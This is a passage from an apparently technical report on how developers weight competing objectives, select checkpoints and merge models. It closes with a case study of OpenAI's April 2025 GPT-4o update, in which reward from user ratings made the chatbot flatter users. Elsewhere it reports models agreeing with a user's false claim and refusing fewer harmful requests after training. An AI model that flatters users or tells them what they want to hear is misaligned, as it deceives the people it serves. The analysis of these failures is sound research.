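Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two objectives have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The plain sum is (0, 1), and a step along it makes no progress on the first objective. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5), so both objectives improve. But (0.5, 1.5) is also 2g₁ + 1.5g₂, a weighted sum of the original gradients. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses at each step. When two objectives conflict, the one with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight, regardless of how important that objective is.

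Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted another method, MGDA, to deep learning. MGDA finds weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. When all the weights are positive, a small step lowers every loss by the same amount, which is this method's version of balance. That amount depends on the units of each loss, and the original implementation rescales the gradients first. Training stops when no small step can lower all the losses at once. Many points on the Pareto front meet that condition, and a developer cannot directly choose which one MGDA reaches.

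The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it "somewhat counterintuitive" that MGDA and a related method, which were meant as alternatives to weighted averages, can be rewritten as ways of computing adaptive loss weights.

### Rules driven by reward statistics

Developers often train language models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's total reward compares with the group's average. A variant called GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them up.

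He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, noticed that models learn some rewards sooner than others. When they trained a model to call software tools, its reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while its reward for correct formatting was still rising. They argue that once nearly all answers earn about the same reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. SAW therefore weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ, within the current batch of answers:

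CVₖ = σₖ / μₖ
weight of reward k = CVₖ / (sum of all CVs)

For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the coefficient of variation (CV) is √((1 − p)/p). Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers pass a safety check and 50% pass a helpfulness check. The CVs are 0.10 and 1.00, so SAW gives helpfulness 91% of the weight. This weighting is sensible if the remaining safety failures are noise, but not if they are the most dangerous answers.

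*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, which adjusts the weights by the remaining room for improvement instead. It multiplies each preset weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the possible reward that the model already earns and γ sets the strength of the effect. The table applies the rules to the same chatbot, with the failure rate as the loss and equal preset weights. The comparison is rough because the rules apply their weights at different stages of the calculation.

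| Rule | What counts as balanced | Weight of safety : helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equal weights | 1 : 1 |
| IMTL-L | Equal weighted losses | 50 : 1 |
| SAW | Weights proportional to relative spread | 1 : 10 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | Weights that shrink as a goal nears its maximum | 1 : 19 |

IMTL-L gives more weight to the goal the model has nearly mastered, while SAW and SA-MRPO give more weight to the other goal. A developer who picks one of these rules is therefore also choosing which goal to prioritize.

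### Settings that developers still choose

He et al. set priorities through a second set of fixed weights, which multiply SAW's own, rather than through SAW itself. In the chatbot example, doubling the fixed weight on safety would still leave safety with only a fifth of the weight of helpfulness. Unlike in a plain weighted sum, the fixed weights alone do not determine the objectives' relative weights.

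The lowest possible reward also affects the weights. SAW needs positive averages, so it shifts any reward that can be negative upwards by the size of its minimum. Suppose the chatbot's designers add a score of −1 for especially dangerous answers, and no answer in the batch receives it. The shifted average rises from 0.99 to 1.99, which halves the CV and lowers safety's weight from 9% to 5%, even though the worst penalty is now harsher. He and colleagues acknowledge that shifting rewards distorts the CV, but report that it did not change the order of the rewards in their experiments, which used two rewards at a time.

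Other schedulers adjust weights to meet targets. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests further edits to an image. Its training uses five rewards, and only the weights for length and diversity change during training. The developers set the targets, the speed of adjustment and all the starting weights beforehand.

The main setting in SA-MRPO is γ. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct but short answers. Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. They kept 0.75 as an "empirical compromise". A weighted sum of the two rewards would be higher at 0.75 than at 1 only if the weight on correctness were less than about 3.4 times the weight on length.

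They also trained the same model on the same two rewards with rival methods. GDPO reached an average accuracy of 42.6% with 487 tokens per answer, SAW 47.4% with 855, and SA-MRPO 49.9% with 856. The gap between SAW and SA-MRPO could be noise, since results varied by about two points between runs. But SA-MRPO was about seven points more accurate than GDPO and its answers were 76% longer, so choosing between these two means choosing a point on the front. DVAO, which was meant to avoid manual tuning, was less accurate than GDPO and gave longer answers, though this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

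### Population-based training

Population-based training searches for weights by testing them directly. Royer and colleagues used it on DomainNet, a collection of about 410,000 images in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings. The task is to recognise which of 345 kinds of object an image shows, and the weights determine how often the model trains on each style. The search works as follows:

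1. Start training 12 copies of a model, each with different weights, on 70% of the training images.
2. After every five passes through the data, rank the copies by their average accuracy across the styles on the other 30%.
3. Replace the three worst copies with duplicates of the three best, including their weights.
4. Change the duplicates' weights slightly at random and continue training.
5. At the end, take the best copy, trace the weights it used at each stage, and train a new model on all the images with that schedule.

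The procedure uses about 9.4 times as much compute as an ordinary run, but it tries more weightings than there are copies. Because of the second step, the selection score is applied repeatedly during training. Royer and colleagues consider this an advantage over gradient-based schedulers, which optimise a stand-in such as the amount of conflict between gradients.

The table compares equal weights with the weights that the search found, for one of the four networks they tested.

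| Image style | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, searched weights | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 58.69 | 58.41 | −0.28 | −0.5% |
| Infographics | 21.58 | 19.30 | −2.28 | −10.6% |
| Paintings | 42.83 | 44.53 | +1.70 | +4.0% |
| Quick drawings | 62.51 | 63.08 | +0.57 | +0.9% |
| Photographs | 58.31 | 60.08 | +1.77 | +3.0% |
| Sketches | 49.05 | 50.23 | +1.18 | +2.4% |
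| Average | 48.83 | 49.27 | +0.44 | −0.1% |

The search raised average accuracy, which its score rewarded, but accuracy on infographics, the hardest style, fell in all four networks. Royer and colleagues warn that ranking copies by a single score may favour tasks whose scores are naturally high or improve quickly, although they did not observe this problem.

They also trained models on pairs of tasks with fixed weights. Equal weights rarely gave the best average, even on Taskonomy, a set of indoor images with tasks such as depth estimation, where the equally weighted training objective matched that average. The proof about searching over weights does not rule this out, because it does not cover the difference between training images and new ones. Royer and colleagues found that training on several tasks mainly improved results on new images, and they suggest that tuning the weights works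 partly by reducing overfitting, or memorising the training data.

Models trained with different priorities can also get similar scores. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour, population-based training and a variant of it gave quite different weights to mouth and facial-hair attributes. The resulting models had almost the same average accuracy, 91.15% and 91.25%.

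### Whether elaborate schedulers help

Researchers disagree about whether schedulers are worth the trouble. Kurin and colleagues compared a plain sum of losses with MGDA, PCGrad, the full version of IMTL and several other methods. They tested them on images of two overlapping handwritten digits, the 40 attributes in CelebA, street scenes from Cityscapes, and simulated robot tasks. When every method could use standard techniques against overfitting, none consistently beat the plain sum. Even a method that draws new random weights at every step did about as well as the others.

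The plain sum was also much faster. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long. With 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and one other method needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the elaborate methods looked better in earlier work partly because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, agree that fixed weights are enough, but disagree that equal weights are. They trained small models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The schedulers reached only points on the trade-off curve that these fixed shares had already traced, and in most runs the schedulers' weights barely changed. When one of the two languages was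 Romanian, which had far fewer examples, a fixed split of 30% to 70% did better on new text than any scheduler.

Their results also show that the scheduler that looks best depends on the weights in the final score. MGDA beat PCGrad when French had 90% of the weight, but lost to it when the weights were equal. Xin and colleagues write that researchers in this field rank methods by an average that is "fixed somewhat arbitrarily".

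Yang and colleagues provide further evidence that the weights matter. In their three-task Cityscapes experiment, a plain sum did 10.6% worse on average than separate models for each task, while the best of 20 fixed weightings did 1.4% better. Kurin and colleagues had found no such problem with two Cityscapes tasks and a different network, so whether a plain sum is good enough seems to depend on the tasks and the model.

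Yang and colleagues also compared 19 weightings to find what good fixed weights have in common. The better ones produced gradients of similar size, losses of similar size and a low condition number, a measure of how stable training is. Their method, AutoScale, uses the first 20% of training to find weights with one of these properties, then keeps them fixed. In a single run, it came close to the best weights found by search.

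This dispute mostly concerns image recognition and translation, and neither 2022 study tested reinforcement learning on language models. SAW also adds less than 3% to training time, so it avoids the main practical objection to schedulers. In the tool-calling experiments, it raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. However, He and colleagues compared it only with equal fixed weights, so tuned fixed weights might do as well.

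### The average relative improvement

Averaging raw scores makes little sense when one task is measured in per cent and another in metres. Researchers therefore often rank methods by the average relative improvement over a baseline, usually a set of separate models that each learn one task. If Mₖ is a method's score on task k, Bₖ is the baseline's score and there are K tasks, then

average relative improvement = (100% / K) × Σ (Mₖ − Bₖ) / Bₖ

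with the sign reversed for tasks where lower scores are better. The formula removes the units, but it also sets an exchange rate. With two tasks, one point on the second offsets B₁/B₂ points on the first. If the baselines are 80 and 20, the rate is four to one. A model that loses 6 points on the first task and gains 2 on the second improves by 1.25% under this metric, although its plain average falls by 2 points. The rate depends on how well the baseline happened to do, not on how much anyone values the tasks.

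The DomainNet results above show the effect on real models. Compared with equal weights, the searched weights raise average accuracy by 0.44 points, but their average relative improvement is −0.1%. Baseline accuracy is low on infographics, so each point lost there changes the relative metric nearly three times as much as a point on photographs. The difference is tiny, but a developer who kept the higher-scoring model would keep a different one under each metric.

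The result can also depend on whether a developer counts successes or failures. Suppose a baseline chatbot answers 80% of harmless requests and refuses 99% of harmful ones, and a new version answers 90% and refuses 98%. Measured by refusals, safety falls by 1%, and the average relative improvement across the two metrics is 5.7%. Measured by answers to harmful requests, which rise from 1% to 2%, safety gets 100% worse, and the average is −44%.

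Yang and colleagues also report two other measures. Total degradation adds up the losses on tasks that got worse and ignores the gains. Mean rank averages a method's ranking across tasks. The table gives some of their results on NYUv2, a set of indoor images with three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating surface angles.

| Method | Average relative improvement | Total degradation | Mean rank |
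|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.97% | 18.88% | 11.67 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | **6.73%** | 3.29% | 4.33 |
| FairGrad, a gradient-based scheduler | 6.35% | **1.04%** | 6.67 |
| AutoScale, equal gradients | 5.85% | 5.39% | **3.33** |

A different method scores best on each measure. The plain sum averages −0.97% because its gains on objects and depth offset most of a loss of almost 19% on surface angles.

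Kurin and colleagues point out that choosing a model by relative improvement assumes that gains on different measures should add up linearly. For Cityscapes, they avoided this assumption by picking the best checkpoint for each measure separately. That works for comparing training methods, but a developer who wants to release one model still has to choose between the checkpoints.

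## Choosing checkpoints and merged models

After settling the rewards, data and weighting, a developer still has to decide when to stop training. Different objectives usually reach their best values at different points in the run, so choosing a checkpoint also means choosing a balance between them. The run has already produced the checkpoints, so comparing them requires only evaluation.

### Why objectives peak at different moments

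A model learns some skills faster than others. In He and colleagues' experiments, the tool-calling reward levelled off while the formatting reward was still rising. Training can also weaken behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 17 percentage points. Long training can also lead a model to memorise its examples, which may hurt performance on rare cases first. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that three methods meant to help under-represented cases did best on the worst-served group early in training and then got worse.

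Suppose a run trains a chatbot only for helpfulness, and the chatbot slowly refuses fewer harmful requests. The three right-hand columns give the selection score for different weights on helpfulness.

| Training step | Helpfulness | Refusal of harm | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 70.5 |
| 200 | 72 | 92 | **86.0** | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| 400 | 80 | 86 | 84.2 | **83.0** | 81.8 |
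| 600 | 84 | 78 | 79.8 | 81.0 | **82.2** |
| 800 | 83 | 70 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 79.1 |

Training from step 400 to step 600 gains 4 points of helpfulness and loses 8 of refusal, so it raises the score only if helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight. Step 800 is worse than step 600 on both goals. Early stopping, which means ending a run or returning to an earlier checkpoint once validation results stop improving, prevents the mistake of choosing a checkpoint like step 800. But using it to choose among steps 0 to 600 settles a trade-off between helpfulness and refusal.

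Performance can also peak partway through a real training run. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) scored four checkpoints of a fine-tuned model on 67 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The step-75 checkpoint solved 46 tasks and the step-100 checkpoint solved 52.5 on average over four attempts, but performance began to fall at steps 125 and 158. The developers released the step-100 checkpoint. For a second version of the model, they chose a checkpoint only by how far its parameters had moved from the original's, aiming for the range that had worked before, so the first version's test results also determined the second's stopping point.

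### How the selection rule changes the result

Researchers encountered the influence of selection rules in domain generalization, where a model trains on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and then faces an unfamiliar kind, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a training method is "incomplete" without a rule for choosing among its models, and criticized some papers for not describing their rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets. The table gives average accuracy on unfamiliar data under three selection rules.

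| Validation data used for selection | Plain training | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the familiar kinds | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each familiar kind in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Images of the unfamiliar kind itself | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

The score for plain training varied by 5.1 points depending on the selection rule, but no method beat plain training by more than one point under any rule. The rule in the bottom row is only a reference, since a developer would not normally have the images it requires. About four fifths of the gap between 67.0% and 63.8% comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which colour is a misleading clue. On the other six datasets, the two rules differ by at most 2.4 points for plain training. The choice of rule matters most when a model can score well on the validation data by relying on a pattern that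 fails elsewhere.

Choosing between average and worst-group accuracy is closer to a conflict of values. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. In one common test, a model must recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs, where blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. If the validation images have the same proportions, misclassifying half of the blond men lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 points. The average weights each group by its number of photographs, regardless of how much anyone thinks the group should count.

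In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison of seven training methods on four datasets of this kind, the rule for choosing settings and stopping points mattered more than the training method. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the worst group's accuracy on test data by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. Plain training reached 73.5% worst-group test accuracy when they selected by the worst group, while the best method under selection by the average reached only 68.4%, even though it balances the groups during training.

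*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that trains a model briefly, then trains a second model more heavily on the examples the first got wrong. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 81.1% when the researchers tuned for that group and 40.6% when they tuned for average accuracy. Tuning for the average typically led to longer training, so part of the difference comes from when training stopped.

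On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% under plain training to 81.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. A small validation set can be enough to choose between such trade-offs. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, 119 validation images with group labels worked as well as the full set of about 1,200.

Later researchers looked for selection rules that do not need those labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that selecting by performance on the worst class, such as "blond" or "not blond", worked surprisingly well when the groups were unlabelled. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared selection by overall performance with rules that consider every group or favour a small gap between groups. Favouring a small gap reduced the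 gap on several datasets without a major loss of accuracy, although a small gap on validation data can be larger on test data.

### Candidates with nearly equal scores

Models with nearly the same selection score can also differ on something the score doesn't measure. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained 50 models to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays, changing only the order of the training images. For each sign, they measured the area under the curve (AUC), which reflects how well a model ranks images with the sign above images without it. The best and worst models never differed by more than 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

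Forde and colleagues also compared the share of true cases that each model detected in men and in women. For one sign of disease, the gap between the sexes varied by 22.6 percentage points across the models. A hospital that picked the model with the highest AUC would in effect have left the size of this gap to chance. Some of the signs in the study had little more than 50 test images per sex, so some of the variation may be specific to those patients. The result still shows why it is worth making a second measurement when models nearly tie.

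They also give an example in which the right choice depends on who the patients are. One imaginary cancer detector is 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, and another is 90% accurate for women and 92% for men. The first has the higher overall accuracy unless women make up more than 87.5% of patients. It would be more accurate overall for skin cancer, but probably not for breast cancer, which is rare in men.

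Near-ties in benchmark scores can also hide differences in how models will respond to later training. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a partly trained language model with about one billion parameters. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its earlier training. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety material made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then received the same fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

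The researchers next applied the same DPO training for general helpfulness to every copy. Refusals fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. In the arithmetic experiment, both copies learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. Before this later training, the safety-text copy had not been ahead on any of the three measures, so a developer who selected by any weighted average of them would have kept the web-text copy and ended up with fewer refusals.

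The order of the training texts also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the safety text first and other web text afterwards, its refusal rate on the harmful prompts in XSTest fell by 50.7 points. With the order reversed, it fell by 34.8 points.

It is less clear whether the safety-text copy was better overall, because it also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' answers were. The effect on refusals also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the extra text came after four trillion tokens of training instead of 49 billion, so it may be small in large commercial models. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model trained on last along with its scores. Developers can also try the later training before choosing a checkpoint. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which adapted DeepSeek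 models to optimisation problems, judged early checkpoints partly by how much they improved after the next stage.

### How language-model developers choose a final checkpoint

Late checkpoints are often so similar that their benchmark ranking depends on noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training stage in 12 settings. On the BLiMP grammar benchmark, averaging results over several checkpoints instead of using one changed the sign of the apparent effect in half of the settings. In one case, a gain of 2.93 points became a loss of 0.28. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also found that performance fluctuated frequently between checkpoints, and examined averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints as a remedy.

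Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, studied how to choose checkpoints of models that answer questions about images. They repeatedly drew 500 to 800 examples from a collection of about 2,400 and checked how consistently the same checkpoint came first. When an AI judge scored each answer separately, consistency was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking the answers of several checkpoints side by side raised it to 0.82, and comparing the finalists in pairs raised it to 0.89. A consistent winner may not be the best model, though, because a judge that always favours long answers would also be consistent.

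Removing images with illegible text also made the rankings steadier, reducing the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between samples from 32.5% to 11.2%. Xu and colleagues had good reason to remove these images, since even people could not tell whether an answer was correct. But they also observed that some models admitted uncertainty about such images while others gave detailed answers that might be invented. Without these images, a checkpoint gets less credit for admitting that it cannot read something.

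They also replace the mean with a score based on percentiles:

S = P₅₀ − β(P₅₀ − P₂₀) + γ(P₈₀ − P₅₀)

P₅₀ is the checkpoint's median score, and P₂₀ and P₈₀ mark its weaker and stronger answers. Rearranged, this is a weighted sum:

S = (1 − β − γ)P₅₀ + βP₂₀ + γP₈₀

The formula makes explicit how strongly a developer wants to avoid bad answers. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, for example, a one-point improvement in the weaker answers counts as much as a 2.5-point improvement in the stronger ones.

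NVIDIA selected its HelpSteer2 checkpoints by MT-Bench, while other developers look at several results and use judgement. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Japanese model saved a checkpoint every 250 million tokens during training on long texts. They tested each one on looking up entries in a long phone book and on writing general Japanese. They wanted to improve look-up without losing general ability, so they kept the checkpoint with the "optimal balance". That phrase does not specify how much of one skill they would trade for the other.

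SLAI T-Rex's developers also call their rule "multi-objective". They wanted lower loss on optimisation problems, stable training and gains after later tuning, and required general abilities to stay "within the expected range". Unlike a weight, this requirement doesn't penalise a loss of general ability within the range, but it rules out any model that falls outside the range, however much that model gains on optimisation problems.

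*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a stricter rule that the developers fixed in advance. To qualify, a checkpoint had to score within one point of an earlier checkpoint on translation, pass tests about its identity and crises, and use tools at least as well as before. Among the qualifying checkpoints, the developers would take the earliest one within two points of the best chat score.

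No checkpoint qualified under the written rule. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed a single identity test by agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The developers waived that test, made step 700 the finalist and disclosed the failure. A manual check of the finalist gave mixed results, and the first author then chose the version to release. The waiver gave one test zero weight after the developers knew the results, but because the rule was written down, readers can see exactly what changed.

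Another approach is to keep the current choice unless a rival beats it on every benchmark. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merges with a checkpoint that the developers had already selected. Averaging 13 late checkpoints gave the best overall rank across the benchmarks, but the developers kept the single checkpoint because no merge was uniformly better. This rule protects users from unnoticed losses, but it resolves every trade-off in favour of whichever candidate the developers selected first.

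### Merging as a choice between parents

The simplest merge combines the parameters of two parent models:

merged model = (1 − λ) × parent A + λ × parent B

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of parent B goes into the merge. Every value gives a new model without further training, so developers can search over λ as they search over reward weights, using little more compute than the tests require. The merge's scores can fall outside the range of its parents' scores. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, averages three models trained from the same checkpoint and releases the result, which did better than all three on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

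Merging can also change which checkpoints look best. For *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), Ranjan, Garg and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. Single models made the fewest errors after about five passes through the data. Between passes 5 and 50 they got worse, while models made by averaging all the checkpoints so far kept improving. The researchers suggest that mistakes learned from wrong labels fluctuate during training, so averaging suppresses them and keeps the patterns learned from correct labels.

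A developer who picks the best single checkpoint before averaging may stop much too early. Ranjan and colleagues recommend averaging first and selecting afterwards. In an experiment with a language model, this improved MMLU scores by more than 1.5 times as much as the usual order. When almost all the labels were correct, the two orders gave nearly identical errors of 9.09% and 9.10%.

Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, merged checkpoints from a single run and gave more weight to those with a lower training loss. One adjustable number controls how sharply the weights fall from the best checkpoint to the worst, so the search stays short however many checkpoints they combine. In one experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then ranked the merges by an "alignment" score:

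alignment = 0.5 × ToxiGen + 0.25 × TruthfulQA (MC1) + 0.25 × TruthfulQA (MC2)

Toxicity, measured by ToxiGen, and truthfulness, measured by MC1 and MC2, each have half of the weight. MC1 and MC2 are two ways of scoring the same TruthfulQA questions. The best merge scored 0.4920 and the last checkpoint of the run scored 0.4863. About 90% of the improvement came from MC1, on which the merge got 17 more of the 817 questions right. ToxiGen fell from 0.5553 to 0.5543, a difference of one item in 940. Yu and Choi used the same tests to choose the best merge and to report its score, so luck may explain part of the gain.

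The weights had little influence on this result, because the last checkpoint would have won only if ToxiGen had about 92% of the weight. The score's omission of helpfulness matters more. The training data was meant half for helpfulness, but neither test measures it, so a merge that gave less useful answers could rank first for "alignment".

### When a merge avoids a trade-off

Some merges improve on both parents. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models, which have only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have learned to act as assistants. Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. On GPQA, it raised the models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. The researchers measured this mismatch with the calibration error, the average gap between a model's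 confidence and how often it is right.

The table gives their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where λ is the share of the instruction-tuned parent. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer behaviour. They used a variant of the formula above that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

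| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | **0.024** | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | **44.3%** | 0.219 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | **77.1%** | **86.4** |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and its calibration error is less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. The apparent conflict between accuracy and calibration was therefore partly avoidable. Hu and colleagues found similar improvements in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, and in the Gemma family, accuracy improved more in larger models.

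But the same merge follows instructions much less reliably, and its ToxiGen score is almost back to the base model's. Even at λ = 0.9, the model loses about two thirds of its safety gain on ToxiGen from instruction tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar drop, from 82.8 to 58.1. Results on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little, and Hu and colleagues note that the base models are already public. They still warn developers to test any merge thoroughly for safety.

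The best value of λ therefore depends on which tests the selection score includes. A developer who ranks the Gemma merges by MMLU-Pro alone would pick λ = 0.4. One who averages MMLU-Pro and IFEval equally would pick λ = 0.9, which scores 58.8 against the instruction-tuned model's 58.5. If the average also included ToxiGen with the same weight, the instruction-tuned model would score higher, by 67.8 to 58.6.

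## Who makes the choice in practice

Benchmark scores rank candidate models, but people choose the benchmark and decide whether to follow the ranking. Companies rarely describe these decisions. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

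### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions at that time. The review had four main parts:

- offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness
- safety evaluations, which could block a release and mostly covered direct harm by malicious users
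- spot checks, known internally as "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, add what happened to the individual candidates. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By their account, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the choice went as follows:

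1. OpenAI kept a handful of versions with the highest scores on tests of intelligence and safety.
2. It gave these to some users. They preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.
3. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated terms.
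4. OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

The two accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers may therefore have overruled a vague doubt or a specific one. Either way, the doubters had no score to weigh against the good test results, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its published guidelines for model behaviour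 already discouraged sycophancy, and measuring it was not especially difficult, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then chose to go back to GG, the version from late March. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

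This second choice is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the first. OpenAI had picked HH without measuring sycophancy, whereas keeping GG meant accepting some sycophancy in return for better maths, science and coding. No benchmark determined how much sycophancy was acceptable for those gains. But this was an emergency, which gave OpenAI good reason to restore the last version that worked.

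### What selection caused and what training caused

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

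Adding a reward signal can change which answer training favours, even if the weight of the old signal stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favours the honest answer. If the developer adds the thumbs-up reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still leads by 0.92 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 1.05 to 1.00.

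OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the employees who examined HH likewise concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The system message may have been a third cause, besides training and selection. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A new system prompt reduced much of the harm that Sunday, but this doesn't prove that the original message was at fault, because a prompt can also suppress behaviour that has another cause.

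Selection failed to remove the sycophancy and probably made it worse. The first round, which judged intelligence and safety, gave sycophancy no weight. The user test probably favored it, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also both a reward in training and one of the measures in A/B tests, and a validation test that reuses a training signal is poorly suited to revealing a fault in that signal.

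OpenAI has not published the finalists' scores, so outsiders cannot determine exactly how much training and selection each contributed to the sycophancy. The formula for omitted goals gives a rough estimate of selection's effect. If user preference had a correlation of 0.5 with flattery, the one users preferred among five finalists would be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average finalist. But if all five had been trained on the new reward signal, choosing a different finalist would not have removed that signal's effect. Training therefore probably produced most of the sycophancy, and the release decision exposed users to it. Rejecting all the finalists would have left users with GG, which was also sycophantic, but less so.

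### How much pressure a user test exerts

A/B tests with users can spoil a single release, but they arguably have little effect on how models develop because they provide so little information. A decision about whether to launch carries one bit, and picking one of five finalists carries 2.3 bits, whereas training adjusts billions of parameters.

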